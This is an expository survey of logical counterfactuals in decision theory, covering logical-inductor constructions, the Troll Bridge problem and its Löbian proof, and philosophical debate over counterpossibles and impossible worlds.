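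### Training traders on past actions

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, adds structure by giving the traders a possible action as an input. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) On day *n*, the agent does the following:

1. It reconstructs every earlier day, working out which action it took and what prices the market set for that action.
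2. It limits how much each trader can still bet, according to how the trader's bets about those actual actions turned out.
3. For each action *a* now available, it tells the traders to assume that it will take *a*, and sets prices from their orders. This gives a separate set of beliefs for each action.
4. It calculates the expected utility of each action from that action's own beliefs and takes the best one.

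The expected utility of *a* is

$$\hat{E}_n[a](U_n) = \sum_{\sigma} \hat{P}_n[a](\sigma)\; U_n(\sigma)$$

where each σ is a string of *n* bits describing a possible world, and the hats mark beliefs that depend on the assumed action.

The agent never divides by the probability of an action, so it never has to compute 0/0 for an action it is sure not to take, and traders can't exploit the ratio of two tiny prices. For the actions the agent actually takes, its beliefs form a logical inductor, even against efficient traders that know which actions it takes.

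The scheme has no such guarantee for the other actions. In the five-and-ten problem, a wealthy trader could undervalue the 10 without losing money, because the agent checks only the trader's predictions about the 5, which are correct. The scheme may do better if the best action varies from day to day, since a trader must then be right about several actions. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline.

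### Exploring at an early stage

Ordinary exploration shows an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that explores predictably. This agent could foresee its own choice, and its conditional expectations for the other actions would become unreliable again. Because a logical inductor improves over time, the paper proposes that the agent explore in a way that an early stage of its inductor can't predict but later stages can.

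*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* gives an algorithm for adding counterfactuals to a logical inductor. Let Pₖ be the prices at an early stage *k*, and Pₙ the prices when the agent acts.

1. The agent explores if the sentence "the price of this sentence at stage *k* is below ε" is true. As with other sentences about their own price, the early stage can't tell whether this one is true.
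2. When the agent explores, a similar sentence with one half in place of ε determines which of two actions it takes.
3. When it doesn't explore, it takes the action with the highest expected utility. If Pₙ gives an action a probability below some small number δ, the agent uses stage *k*'s expectation for that action, conditional on exploring. For any other action it uses its latest beliefs.

The test case is a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor is the agent's own inductor one stage earlier, and box B contains a million dollars times the probability she gives to the agent's taking only box B. Let action 1 be taking only box B and action 2 taking both boxes. Then

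$$U_n = 1{,}000{,}000 \cdot P_{n-1}(A_n = 1) + 1{,}000 \cdot [A_n = 2]$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise.

By stage *n* − 1, the inductor has had time to compute the prices of stage *k*. The predictor therefore knows whether the agent is exploring and what it will do. Taking both boxes while exploring yields only 1,000, so the agent takes only box B and gets nearly 1,000,000. With ordinary exploration, the agent would have valued taking both boxes at about 1,001,000.

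This agent fails after a small change to the problem. Let X be a sentence that looks like a fair coin toss to the predictor but that the agent can evaluate by the time it acts. The agent now gets an extra 1,000,000 if it takes both boxes and X is true. It should take both boxes exactly when X is true. The predictor then gives each action probability one half, so the agent gets 1,501,000 when X is true and 500,000 when it is false, for an average of 1,000,500. This is slightly more than the 1,000,000 it would get from always taking only box B.

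Suppose the agent follows this policy and X is false. It correctly values taking only box B at 500,000. For taking both boxes, it uses the estimate from stage *k*. The inductor hasn't yet determined whether X is true at that stage, so the estimate is 1,000 + ½ × 1,000,000 = 501,000. The agent would therefore take both boxes, contrary to the policy. It needs an estimate that uses the late stage's information about X but not its information about exploration.

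### Choosing policies early

*Policy selection solves most problems* combines early and late knowledge by having the early stage choose a policy, which is a program that reads the later prices and returns an action. The early stage explores among policies, so it can learn how much the agent earns from a policy such as "take both boxes if the later prices show that X is true". The agent also learns to refuse to pay in the blackmail case.

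Someone still has to decide how early the agent should choose its policy. The inductor must have run long enough to have sensible beliefs, but not so long that its beliefs already settle the prediction the policy is supposed to influence. Choosing earlier lets the agent handle more problems, but it then relies on cruder beliefs and learns more slowly. The post calls the method a "dirty trick" and gives no principled way to choose the stage.

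Exploring policies also helps in games. If an agent explores by predictably cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player can defect, so the agent probably learns to defect too. *Predictable Exploration* suggests exploring a policy of cooperating with a slightly higher probability than the agent assigns to the other player cooperating. The other player then has a reason to cooperate, and two players with this policy push each other towards full cooperation. However, a shrewd opponent might hold out for an even more generous policy.

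Proof-based agents can't easily use an early stage in this way. The agent would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to see that the predictor's reasoning is sound. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* argues that the agent probably can't do both, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor is more likely to succeed because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger reasoner.

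### Keeping the action secret

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* combines the two stages differently, with an explicit definition of logical counterfactuals:

$$P_n(\varphi \mid \psi) := \sum_{y} P_k(\varphi \mid \psi \wedge Y = y)\; P_n(Y = y)$$

Here ψ is a sentence such as "the agent takes both boxes", and Y is a variable that is independent of ψ under the probabilities at stage *k*. The early stage estimates what would result from the action for each value of Y, and the late stage supplies the probabilities of those values. In the case where early exploration failed, Y can be X. An agent that knows X is false then values taking both boxes at 1,000 instead of 501,000, and correctly takes only box B.

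Y must be independent of the agent's action. If Y were the prediction, the late stage would know it and hold it fixed, and the agent would reason like a causal agent. But useful information is often correlated with the action, so the construction turns the information X into a variable Y that keeps as much of X as possible while remaining independent of the action. This resembles a task in differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a group without exposing any individual, except that here the information to be hidden is the agent's own action.

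The construction builds Y one value at a time:

1. Among all pairs of an action and a value of X, find the one with the smallest remaining probability of that value given that action.
2. For every other action, choose some value of X that still has probability left, and cut off a piece of the same size, using random bits if necessary.
3. Join these pieces into one value of Y, remove them, and repeat until nothing is left.

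Each value of Y has the same probability whichever action is taken, so Y is independent of the action. Y and the action together determine X. The result is a thin counterfactual, and which one we get depends on the free choice in step 2.

For example, let X be a prediction that is right 90% of the time, whichever action the agent explores. When the agent takes only box B, the predictor wrongly expects it to take both 10% of the time, and this is the smallest piece. When the agent takes both boxes, the predictor wrongly expects one 10% of the time, and we can join the smallest piece to these cases. Y then represents only whether the predictor is right. Or we can join the smallest piece to some of the cases in which the agent takes both boxes and the predictor correctly expects this. Y then has three values: the predictor expects both boxes whatever the agent does (10%), expects one box whatever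 it does (10%), or matches the agent (80%).

Suppose that by a late stage it is settled that the agent will take only box B and that the predictor foresaw this. If Y records only whether she is right, she would also have foreseen the agent taking both boxes, so taking both is worth $1,000. With the three-valued Y, the chance that she would still have filled box B is one in nine, so taking both is worth about $112,000. Both versions of Y fit the same probabilities, as both answers about the coin did.

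The post was later amended to note that it had major flaws. The examples and the main theorem work only if Y by itself carries as much information as possible about X, but the original condition measured the information Y gives someone who already knows the action. In the coin example, "the guess and the coin differ" reveals the coin completely to someone who knows the guess, but reveals nothing about the coin to anyone else. The corrected condition therefore correctly holds the coin fixed.

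The correction doesn't help with the opponent whose move depends on a digit of pi. If X is the opponent's move, the corrected condition holds the move fixed, which is wrong. If X includes both the move and the digit, holding either fixed satisfies the condition equally well. This fits the author's further admission that the choice of X "is doing a lot of work" and that making X rich enough isn't sufficient.

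The theorem covers problems whose utility a program can compute in polynomial time from the agent's action, the prices that earlier stages give to each action, and sentences that, like X, are true exactly when an earlier stage prices them below some threshold. The earlier stages mustn't lag too far behind the agent. For any such problem, there is a logical inductor such that, for every *n*, some early stage *k*, positive numbers ε and δ, and pseudorandom Y let the agent do at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, up to an error that approaches zero.

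The result is weaker than it may seem. The proof sketch obtains the inductor by adding a trader with a large budget that bids up the price of the best constant action, and an agent with a different logical inductor might do worse. The agent also receives *k* and Y from outside, and *k* must be earlier than the weakest predictor in the problem. Finally, the comparison leaves out policies that respond to information. In the case with X, the theorem covers the 1,000,000 from always taking only box B, but not the average of 1,000,500 from the best policy.

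### A test for good counterfactuals

Another approach starts with a decision problem in which an agent needs good counterfactuals to succeed. The agent states an expected utility for every action, and the environment usually carries out the action with the highest one. With a small probability ε, it carries out a random action instead. Before stating these utilities, the agent receives an accurate probability distribution over the whole problem, including its own behaviour, and an observation that reveals whether the environment will choose at random. The agent succeeds if it gets high utility and states an accurate expected utility for the action that the environment carries out.

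An agent that ignores the observation can use conditional expectations, since the substitutions give every action a positive probability, but it may miss useful information. An agent that updates on the observation in the ordinary way learns that no substitution is coming, so the actions it won't take then have probability zero. This is a small version of the conflict between the early and late stages of an inductor.

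One solution works for problems in which the observation encodes two independent things, whether a substitution is coming and a hidden state of the world, and utility depends only on the hidden state and the action. The agent can tell whether a substitution is coming, but it doesn't know how the observation encodes the state. Each way of decoding the state is a thin counterfactual, because it matches observations on ordinary days with observations on days with a substitution. The agent uses its probability distribution to calculate the utility it would get with each decoding, and adopts the best one. It then decodes the hidden state, ignores the rest of the observation, and conditions on each action in turn.

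This agent provably gets the highest utility possible in the environment. If utilities never exceed U_max in absolute value, then on ordinary days the value it assigns to the action it takes is within 4U_max√ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − √ε. But the agent chooses decodings only by the utility they earn, so it has no reason to prefer one over another that earns the same utility, even if the two disagree about the actions it doesn't take.

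The solution also excludes some of the problems that are hard for logical inductors. It doesn't allow for a predictor who knows what the agent usually does but can't foresee a substitution, because her prediction would depend on the agent's habits, whereas utility here depends only on the action and a state that the agent doesn't influence. The agent isn't a logical inductor either, and relies on an idealised oracle for a distribution that already takes its own behaviour into account.

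### What the designer has to supply

Each construction meets at least one requirement for logical counterfactuals only by assumption. Benson-Tilsen's scheme gives a definite answer about every action, but it assumes that traders who were right about the actions taken are also right about those not taken. With early exploration, predictors change along with the action only if the designer has picked a stage whose exploration the predictors can foresee. The differential-privacy construction makes the same assumption about predictors, and it keeps unrelated facts fixed only if the designer has chosen suitable information for X. In the test environment, unrelated facts stay fixed because the problem already contains a hidden state that the action can't affect.

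## Can an agent's own proofs make a safe action look disastrous?

The chicken rule and exploration both give an agent a reason to take an action other than expecting it to turn out well. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which this other reason makes a safe action look certain to end badly. Abram Demski wrote up the problem in *Troll Bridge*, with a story that probably came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

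An agent has to get across a river. Wading through the stream is worth 0, and crossing by the bridge is worth 10. A troll under the bridge blows it up if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", in which case the agent gets −10. In the first version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, return -10
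    if A() = cross, return 10
    otherwise, return 0
```

Hardly any mathematician doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent looks for proofs about its actions, starting with the best outcome, and "stay" means that it keeps off the bridge:

```
A():
    if "A() = cross implies U() = 10" is provable, cross
    if "A() = stay implies U() = 10" is provable, stay
    if "A() = cross implies U() = 0" is provable, cross
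    if "A() = stay implies U() = 0" is provable, stay
    otherwise, stay
```

An agent that searches in this order takes the 10 in the five-and-ten problem. At the bridge it stays.

### The proof

Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". Peano arithmetic can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if there is a proof that crossing yields 10 or a proof that crossing yields 0.
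4. Either of these contradicts S about the result of crossing. There is therefore a proof that the agent does not cross.
5. A false supposition implies anything, so there is also a proof that crossing yields 10. The agent checks for this first, and crosses if it finds it. There is therefore a proof that the agent does cross.
6. By lines 4 and 5, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent has crossed, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
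7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, then U = −10. This is S.
8. We have derived S from the supposition in line 1, so if S is provable, then S.
9. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

In symbols, lines 8 and 9 are

$$\vdash \Box S \to S, \quad\text{so}\quad \vdash S$$

Line 9 depends on no suppositions. The agent finds the proof of S and an easy proof that staying yields 0. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent finds no proof of anything better, so it stays.

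The order of the first two lines matters. Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. We can't infer "if X, then S" from "if X, then □S → S", because X might be the sentence □S → S itself. *Pitfalls with Proofs* restates the argument and avoids this problem by first supposing that S is provable.

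The agent's refusal is defensible. Crossing is safe only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Löb's theorem a consistent Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent that acts only on proofs should therefore not cross the bridge.

Demski objects to the agent's belief in S. Since the agent can't tell whether its logic is consistent, it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across the bridge. This violates the requirement that counterfactuals not change unrelated facts.

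As in the five-and-ten problem, the search order keeps "I cross" consistent with Peano arithmetic. But Peano arithmetic also can't rule out its own inconsistency, and by S the agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

### Short proofs of the wrong result

Eisenstat devised the problem to refute the conjecture that a legitimate counterfactual consequence is one whose proof is much shorter than the proof of its opposite. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version in which action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

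Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 0. To see why, suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. Then Peano arithmetic must be consistent, and the agent's search must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. Since Peano arithmetic can check that proof, it can prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the supposition is false.

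Peano arithmetic can't prove the opposite claim, that action 1 yields something other than 0, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have received 0 by taking action 1, and even that Peano arithmetic would have been inconsistent. Intuitively, the agent would have received 10.

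The lengths of two proofs can be compared only if both exist, so Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of at most *n* symbols. Peano arithmetic can then prove that action 1 implies U = 10 by tracing the agent's full run, which ends in action 2. This proof must have more than *n* symbols, because the agent would take action 1 if it found a shorter one. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. If *n* rises from a million to a trillion, the shorter proof roughly doubles in length, while the minimum length of the longer one rises a millionfold.

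Eisenstat blames the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step reasons from effect back to cause. The step is logically valid, but Pearl's interventions cut this link, and Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of them. The same step appears in line 3 of the bridge proof.

### A troll for agents that take risks

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. Demski therefore gives a second version, for an agent that assigns probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable. It follows three rules in order:

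1. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses.
2. If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross. As before, let S be "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

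1. Suppose that S is provable. The agent is then certain of S.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses. The third rule can't be the reason, because under that rule crossing would be worth −10 and staying 0. The agent must have assigned probability 0 to crossing.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
4. So if S is provable, then S. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent is now certain of S without any supposition, so it values crossing at −10 and stays.

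This time the refusal itself seems to be a mistake. The agent can't be sure that its own logic is sound, so it should allow some chance that it would cross for the bad reason. If that chance is 1%, crossing should be worth

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10) = 9.8$$

which is far better than 0. The proof works for any loss, however small. If an explosion cost only a millionth of a unit, the same 1% would make crossing worth about 9.9, but the agent would still refuse. It would be reasonable to refuse if the agent thought its logic was probably inconsistent. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also finds, however, this agent refuses whatever its prior beliefs.

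The 1% has no effect because conditional expectation uses the probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses, and S makes this probability 1. Something similar happens to the agent that would take the better of two actions only if cosmic rays had damaged it. But that agent has independent evidence about when it would take the action, while the agent at the bridge relies on a proof that works only because the agent would act on it.

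Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In Troll Bridge, inconsistent logic would cause both the crossing and the explosion. On this view, proof-based agents make the same mistake as evidential ones because both treat an action as an observation, adding "I cross" to what they know and seeing what follows. Demski is generally dissatisfied with how the smoking lesion problem is set up and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion".

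### Crossing for years and then stopping

An agent could test the bridge by exploring, but exploration, like the chicken rule, makes it cross for some reason other than that crossing is a good idea. Demski connects the chicken rule to exploration through a series of similar rules: an agent may take an action because it has proved that it won't, because it gives the action probability 0, because it gives the action a probability below ε, or at random with probability ε.

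The corresponding troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses to explore or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The proof is nearly the same. If it is provable that crossing on a given day yields −10, the agent crosses that day only if it is exploring or Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and in either case the troll blows up the bridge.

According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 on each ordinary crossing, and appear to have learned that the bridge is safe. Then one day it finds the proof and stops crossing. Demski omits the derivation because it is more complicated than the others.

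*Policy selection solves most problems* contains an earlier sketch, which Demski had not checked in detail. In it, staying yields 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0. Suppose that by an early stage of the inductor there is a proof that crossing on day *n* yields 0. If *n* is large enough, the inductor's estimates reflect this proof, so the agent's policy is to stay. The agent then crosses only to explore and gets 0, and by Löb's theorem the supposed proof exists. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays the refusal to cross, since the proof eventually affects the estimates at that stage too.

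Paul Christiano doubted this argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a sentence is proved, the trader is eliminated immediately. He expected a similar result with ordinary inductors, whose prices only approach $1, but accepted that the difference might block the proof.

This difference seems important because a wealthy trader might keep an ordinary inductor's expected value of crossing high for some time after a proof appeared. The agent would then cross without exploring, and the bridge would hold, so the existence of a proof would not imply that crossing was bad. The result is fairly secure for inductors that accept proofs at once, but for ordinary ones it needs an argument that such delays eventually end.

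The troll can also cause problems for an agent that learns by trial and error and doesn't use proofs. Every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion, so an agent that starts out pessimistic may never learn to cross. If it starts with high enough expectations of crossing, it crosses from the beginning and the bridge holds every time. A logical agent can fail even if it starts with excellent beliefs, because a proof can overturn them.

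### Is the agent reasoning badly?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* defended the proof-based agent by restating its reasoning. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up.

Demski agreed that this isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to a bad way of playing chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and concludes that the move is bad. The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day may have good reason to think like this. Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be evidence of further mistakes, but not if the move looks foolish only because of those expected mistakes.

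The two versions of the problem differ on this test. The proof-based agent has an independent reason for suspicion. It acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe, so if it crossed, something would have gone wrong. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Its reasoning is circular. It expects to cross only for the bad reason because it thinks crossing is bad, and it thinks crossing is bad because of that expectation.

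Another defence is that the agent is right about itself, because anyone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. Another commenter replied that these counterfactuals are correct for an observer, but not for the agent while it is deciding, and Demski agreed. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory still think it is perfectly sensible for the agent to believe that its action controls whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. Demski thinks that whether the problem counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is sensible.

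### Is the problem well posed?

The proof supposes both that the agent crosses and that the agent can prove crossing disastrous. Logic allows any supposition, however absurd, as long as the conclusion remains conditional on it. The two programs also have definite outputs: the agent stays, and U is 0. The proof is therefore not a trick like the one in Russell's paradox, though its suppositions may make it look like one.

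The argument needs the troll as well as the suppositions. Suppose we try to prove "if the agent crosses, then 1 = 2" in the same way, without a troll. Assuming that this sentence is provable and that the agent crosses, we can show at most that Peano arithmetic *proves* 1 = 2, but Löb's theorem requires us to derive 1 = 2 itself. The argument works at the bridge because we only have to derive an explosion, and the troll's rule is to blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction.

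A more serious worry is what counts as "a dumb reason" to cross. If it meant crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, the troll would just be punishing anyone whose counterfactuals disagree with proofs, and Demski accepts that this would beg the question. The reason should be one that supporters of the theory being tested would themselves call bad. Someone who wants agents to act on proofs can hardly object to inconsistent logic as an example.

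The argument also relies on the agent's code. A commenter suggested that the argument would fail if the last line of the proof-based agent were "otherwise, cross", since crossing would no longer show that the agent had proved anything. This change makes no difference in the program above, because the agent can always prove that staying yields 0 and so never reaches the last line.

Demski gave a more general reply, that the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent acts by default, but had not checked this variant in detail. In this variant, the agent no longer seems to control arithmetic, but its argument against crossing is still circular. The commenter also proposed an agent that goes through all possible utilities from highest to lowest. Demski showed that the proof also works for this agent, and the commenter agreed. If the probabilistic agent crosses when its options are tied,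 the troll can blow up the bridge whenever there is a tie.

### Agents that have not found the proof

No real agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. In an August 2019 comment, Sauer argued that an agent would cross if it handled logical uncertainty reasonably and was confident but not certain of its own consistency. Demski replied that such an agent would still become certain of S once it found the proof.

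A later objection was that there might be no proof to find. If "provable" means provable in Peano arithmetic, a limited agent might cross because it hasn't yet found a proof that exists, so the argument fails at the step that rules out an ordinary decision to cross. If "provable" means that the agent can find the proof, only finitely many sentences are provable, and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

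Demski's answer was a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch published in 2019. Let □ₖ mean "provable in at most *k* symbols", and let φₖ be a sentence about *k*. Under certain assumptions about how efficiently the system can check its own proofs, the theorem is roughly as follows:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box_k \varphi_k \to \varphi_k \text{ for all large } k, \text{ then } \varphi_k \text{ has a proof of at most } k \text{ symbols for all large } k$$

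*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) weakens one of the theorem's assumptions by allowing the number of symbols needed to check a proof to be polynomial in the proof's length, not just proportional to it. The paper applies the theorem to a program that cooperates if it finds, within *k* symbols, a proof that its opponent cooperates. When this program faces a copy of itself and *k* is large enough, each finds such a proof and both cooperate. Agents with finite searches can therefore have self-fulfilling proofs.

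Demski acknowledges that a limited agent's search might not find the right proof, and an agent that hasn't found it may cross safely. Sauer's agent is safe only as long as it doesn't discover the argument.

Another commenter suggested that the agent should notice where its reasoning is heading and stop. But the proof is short, so the agent might have to stop before its beliefs about anything else had become sensible. It would also need a rule for deciding which thoughts to avoid, and it would have no way to correct that rule if it wrongly avoided a useful thought.

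Erasing the proof after finding it can also be dangerous. Demski imagines a predictor that rewards one action and punishes all the others, but only if the agent ever realises this arrangement exists. An agent that realised this and then erased the knowledge could still be punished, and would no longer know how to avoid it.

Designers can't simply remove the chicken rule either, because spurious proofs would return, and Demski considers these much more common than troll bridges. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for giving agents counterfactuals that are separate from their conditional probabilities. Another possible conclusion is that the problem is too hard and agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

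## Are there correct logical counterfactuals, or only coherent ones?

Eisenstat's proposal to separate an agent's counterfactuals from its conditional probabilities leaves open what the counterfactuals should be. Ideally they would match the facts about what would have happened, but when an action is logically impossible, it is hard to say what such a fact could be. Philosophers disagree about whether a counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) can ever be false, and some researchers who study artificial agents think it is a mistake to look for correct counterfactuals.

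### Trivial truth

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals, on which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in all those most similar to ours. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds and so no counterexamples. Every counterpossible (a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible) is therefore true, just as "every unicorn is hornless" is true if there are no unicorns.

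The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) illustrates the result with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed" seems true and "they would not have been amazed" seems false, but both are true on the standard account.

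The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that all counterpossibles, counterfactuals with impossible if-parts, are true. He grants in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is" sound incompatible, even though whales could not have been fish. In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson (2015) argues that some counterpossibles seem false because people rely on a fallible rule of thumb. When two conditionals have the same if-part and opposite then-parts, people who accept one reject the other, but this rule works only when the if-part is possible.

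Williamson also argues that the apparent counterexamples fail when examined closely. Suppose someone is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and answers 11. "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got it wrong" seems clearly better than "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got it right". But 5 + 7 = 13 leads to 0 = 1, just as 2 + 2 = 5 does, so a person with 0 right answers would also have 1 right answer, and the second counterfactual would hold too.

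Berto, French and colleagues (2017) reply in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* that the two conclusions don't rest on the same assumptions. "I would have got it wrong" needs only the facts that the answer was 11 and that 11 is not 13. "I would have got it right" also needs the rules for adding and subtracting, which the supposition puts in doubt. What we hold fixed depends on the context. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians hold all of arithmetic fixed, so they can say that if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be both prime (because no number from 2 to *p* divides it) and composite (because it is larger than *p*). In other contexts, we don't have to hold that much fixed.

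Williamson's rule of thumb also fails to predict what people think. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday". Someone who used the rule would reject one of these only after accepting the other.

Berto and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, but the dispute matters less for decision theory than one might expect. Williamson's claim is about the meaning of English sentences. If it is correct, counterpossibles are no more useful for comparing actions than material conditionals are, and an agent needs another way to compare them.

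Demski draws a similar distinction in a comment on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, treating everyday counterfactuals as conditional probabilities from another standpoint, such as that of one's earlier self or a reasonable third party. For example, "If it had rained, we would not have come" describes what one could have expected before setting out. Demski doubts that this directly helps an agent decide, although choosing with the probabilities from an early stage of a logical inductor is a similar idea.

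### Impossible worlds

Philosophers who think some counterpossibles are false usually keep the standard account and add impossible worlds to it. In Berto and colleagues' version, each sentence A has a relation that links a world *w* to the worlds that are just like *w* except that A holds there. "If A were the case, B would be" is true at *w* when B holds at every world this relation links to *w*.

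At possible worlds, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. At an impossible world, each sentence has its own truth value, and no rules connect these values. A sentence can therefore be true there without its consequences being true. For example, a sum that is actually false can be true there without changing the rest of arithmetic.

The relation has to satisfy a few conditions:

- Every world linked to *w* for the sentence A is a world where A holds.
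- If A already holds at *w*, then *w* is linked to itself.
- If A is possible, only possible worlds are linked to a possible *w*.

The second condition, which Lewis called weak centering, guarantees that if A is true and "if A were the case, B would be" is true, then B is true. So an agent's counterfactuals about the action it takes must agree with what happens. The third condition keeps impossible worlds from changing the truth of ordinary counterfactuals.

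These conditions are too weak to guide an agent. If an agent chooses the 10 in the five-and-ten problem, we can link the actual world to an impossible one where it takes the 5 and gets 5, or to one where it takes the 5 and gets nothing. Both choices satisfy all three conditions. Berto and colleagues leave the selection to context, which is reasonable for a theory of conversation, since speakers usually know what the conversation is about. But an agent that must construct its own counterfactuals needs somebody to supply the context, much as functional decision theory needs somebody to supply its graph.

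This theory also makes it harder to argue that an agent's output and its copy's output would change together. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but on this theory "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus" is false. So one can't always swap two names for the same thing inside a counterpossible. Berto and colleagues have good reasons for this, but it rules out a simple argument that copies change together. Even though "my program's output" and "my twin's output" name the same number, an impossible world may assign them different numbers.

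The philosopher Hartry Field, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that we can say a good deal about what would follow if the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, were false, but nothing sensible about how things would be if there were no number 17. He explains that the second supposition doesn't indicate which mathematics would replace ours. "My program returns 5" seems closer to the second case, because it changes one result without supplying an alternative theory of computation.

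### No fact about untaken actions

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed doing without impossible worlds. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A, then takes action X but feels that it could have taken Y instead. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, it must believe in a world where A returns Y, and no such world is coherent.

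Under the position Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, the robot should drop that belief. On this view, there are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes, with no fact about what would have followed from another action. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each option and choose on that basis. The answers are material conditionals, which are informative only until the robot works out its choice. After that, every conditional about an untaken action is trivially true.

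Proof-based agents already reason like this, which counts in the position's favour, but the position also has the same problems they do. A robot that becomes certain of its action too early can be misled by a spurious proof, and blocking such proofs seems to require the chicken rule. Taylor raises the further problem that whether an action was good depends on who is asking. An observer with more computing power may know in advance what the robot will do. This observer can conclude nothing informative from supposing that the robot does something else, and so has no basis for calling its choice a mistake.

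Taylor came to prefer a different answer, in which an agent's source code depends on its policy. A program can produce only one policy, so if the robot's policy had been to take Y on seeing that its code is A, its code would have been something else, say B, and it would never have seen A. The original question wrongly keeps the observation of A while changing the policy that A produces. The correct supposition is that the programmers wrote B and the robot runs it, which involves no contradiction.

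Taylor's account resembles Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose it is another kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares objected that a predictor has studied the agent's actual program. Taylor's account can answer this objection because its counterfactual world also has a different past. If the programmers had written B, the predictor would have studied B. It is less clear that a copy of A that someone built independently on the far side of the universe would also be different.

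Demski's main worry was that a world where the agent has different source code may differ in too many other ways. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and going left has always given a reward of 10, while going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world that produced an agent that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such worlds rarely contain the five-and-ten problem, and going right in them usually gives 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that isn't available in its own world.

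The agent might even go right regularly. Demski imagined alternative programs with built-in exceptions. The *N*th program goes right if it has had at least *N* turns and has gone right on at most 1/*N* of them. If one in ten of the worlds that produce such programs is extremely rich, one of the first ten or so is probably rich. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than about 90% of the time, going right would match what the program in the rich world does, so the agent goes right again.

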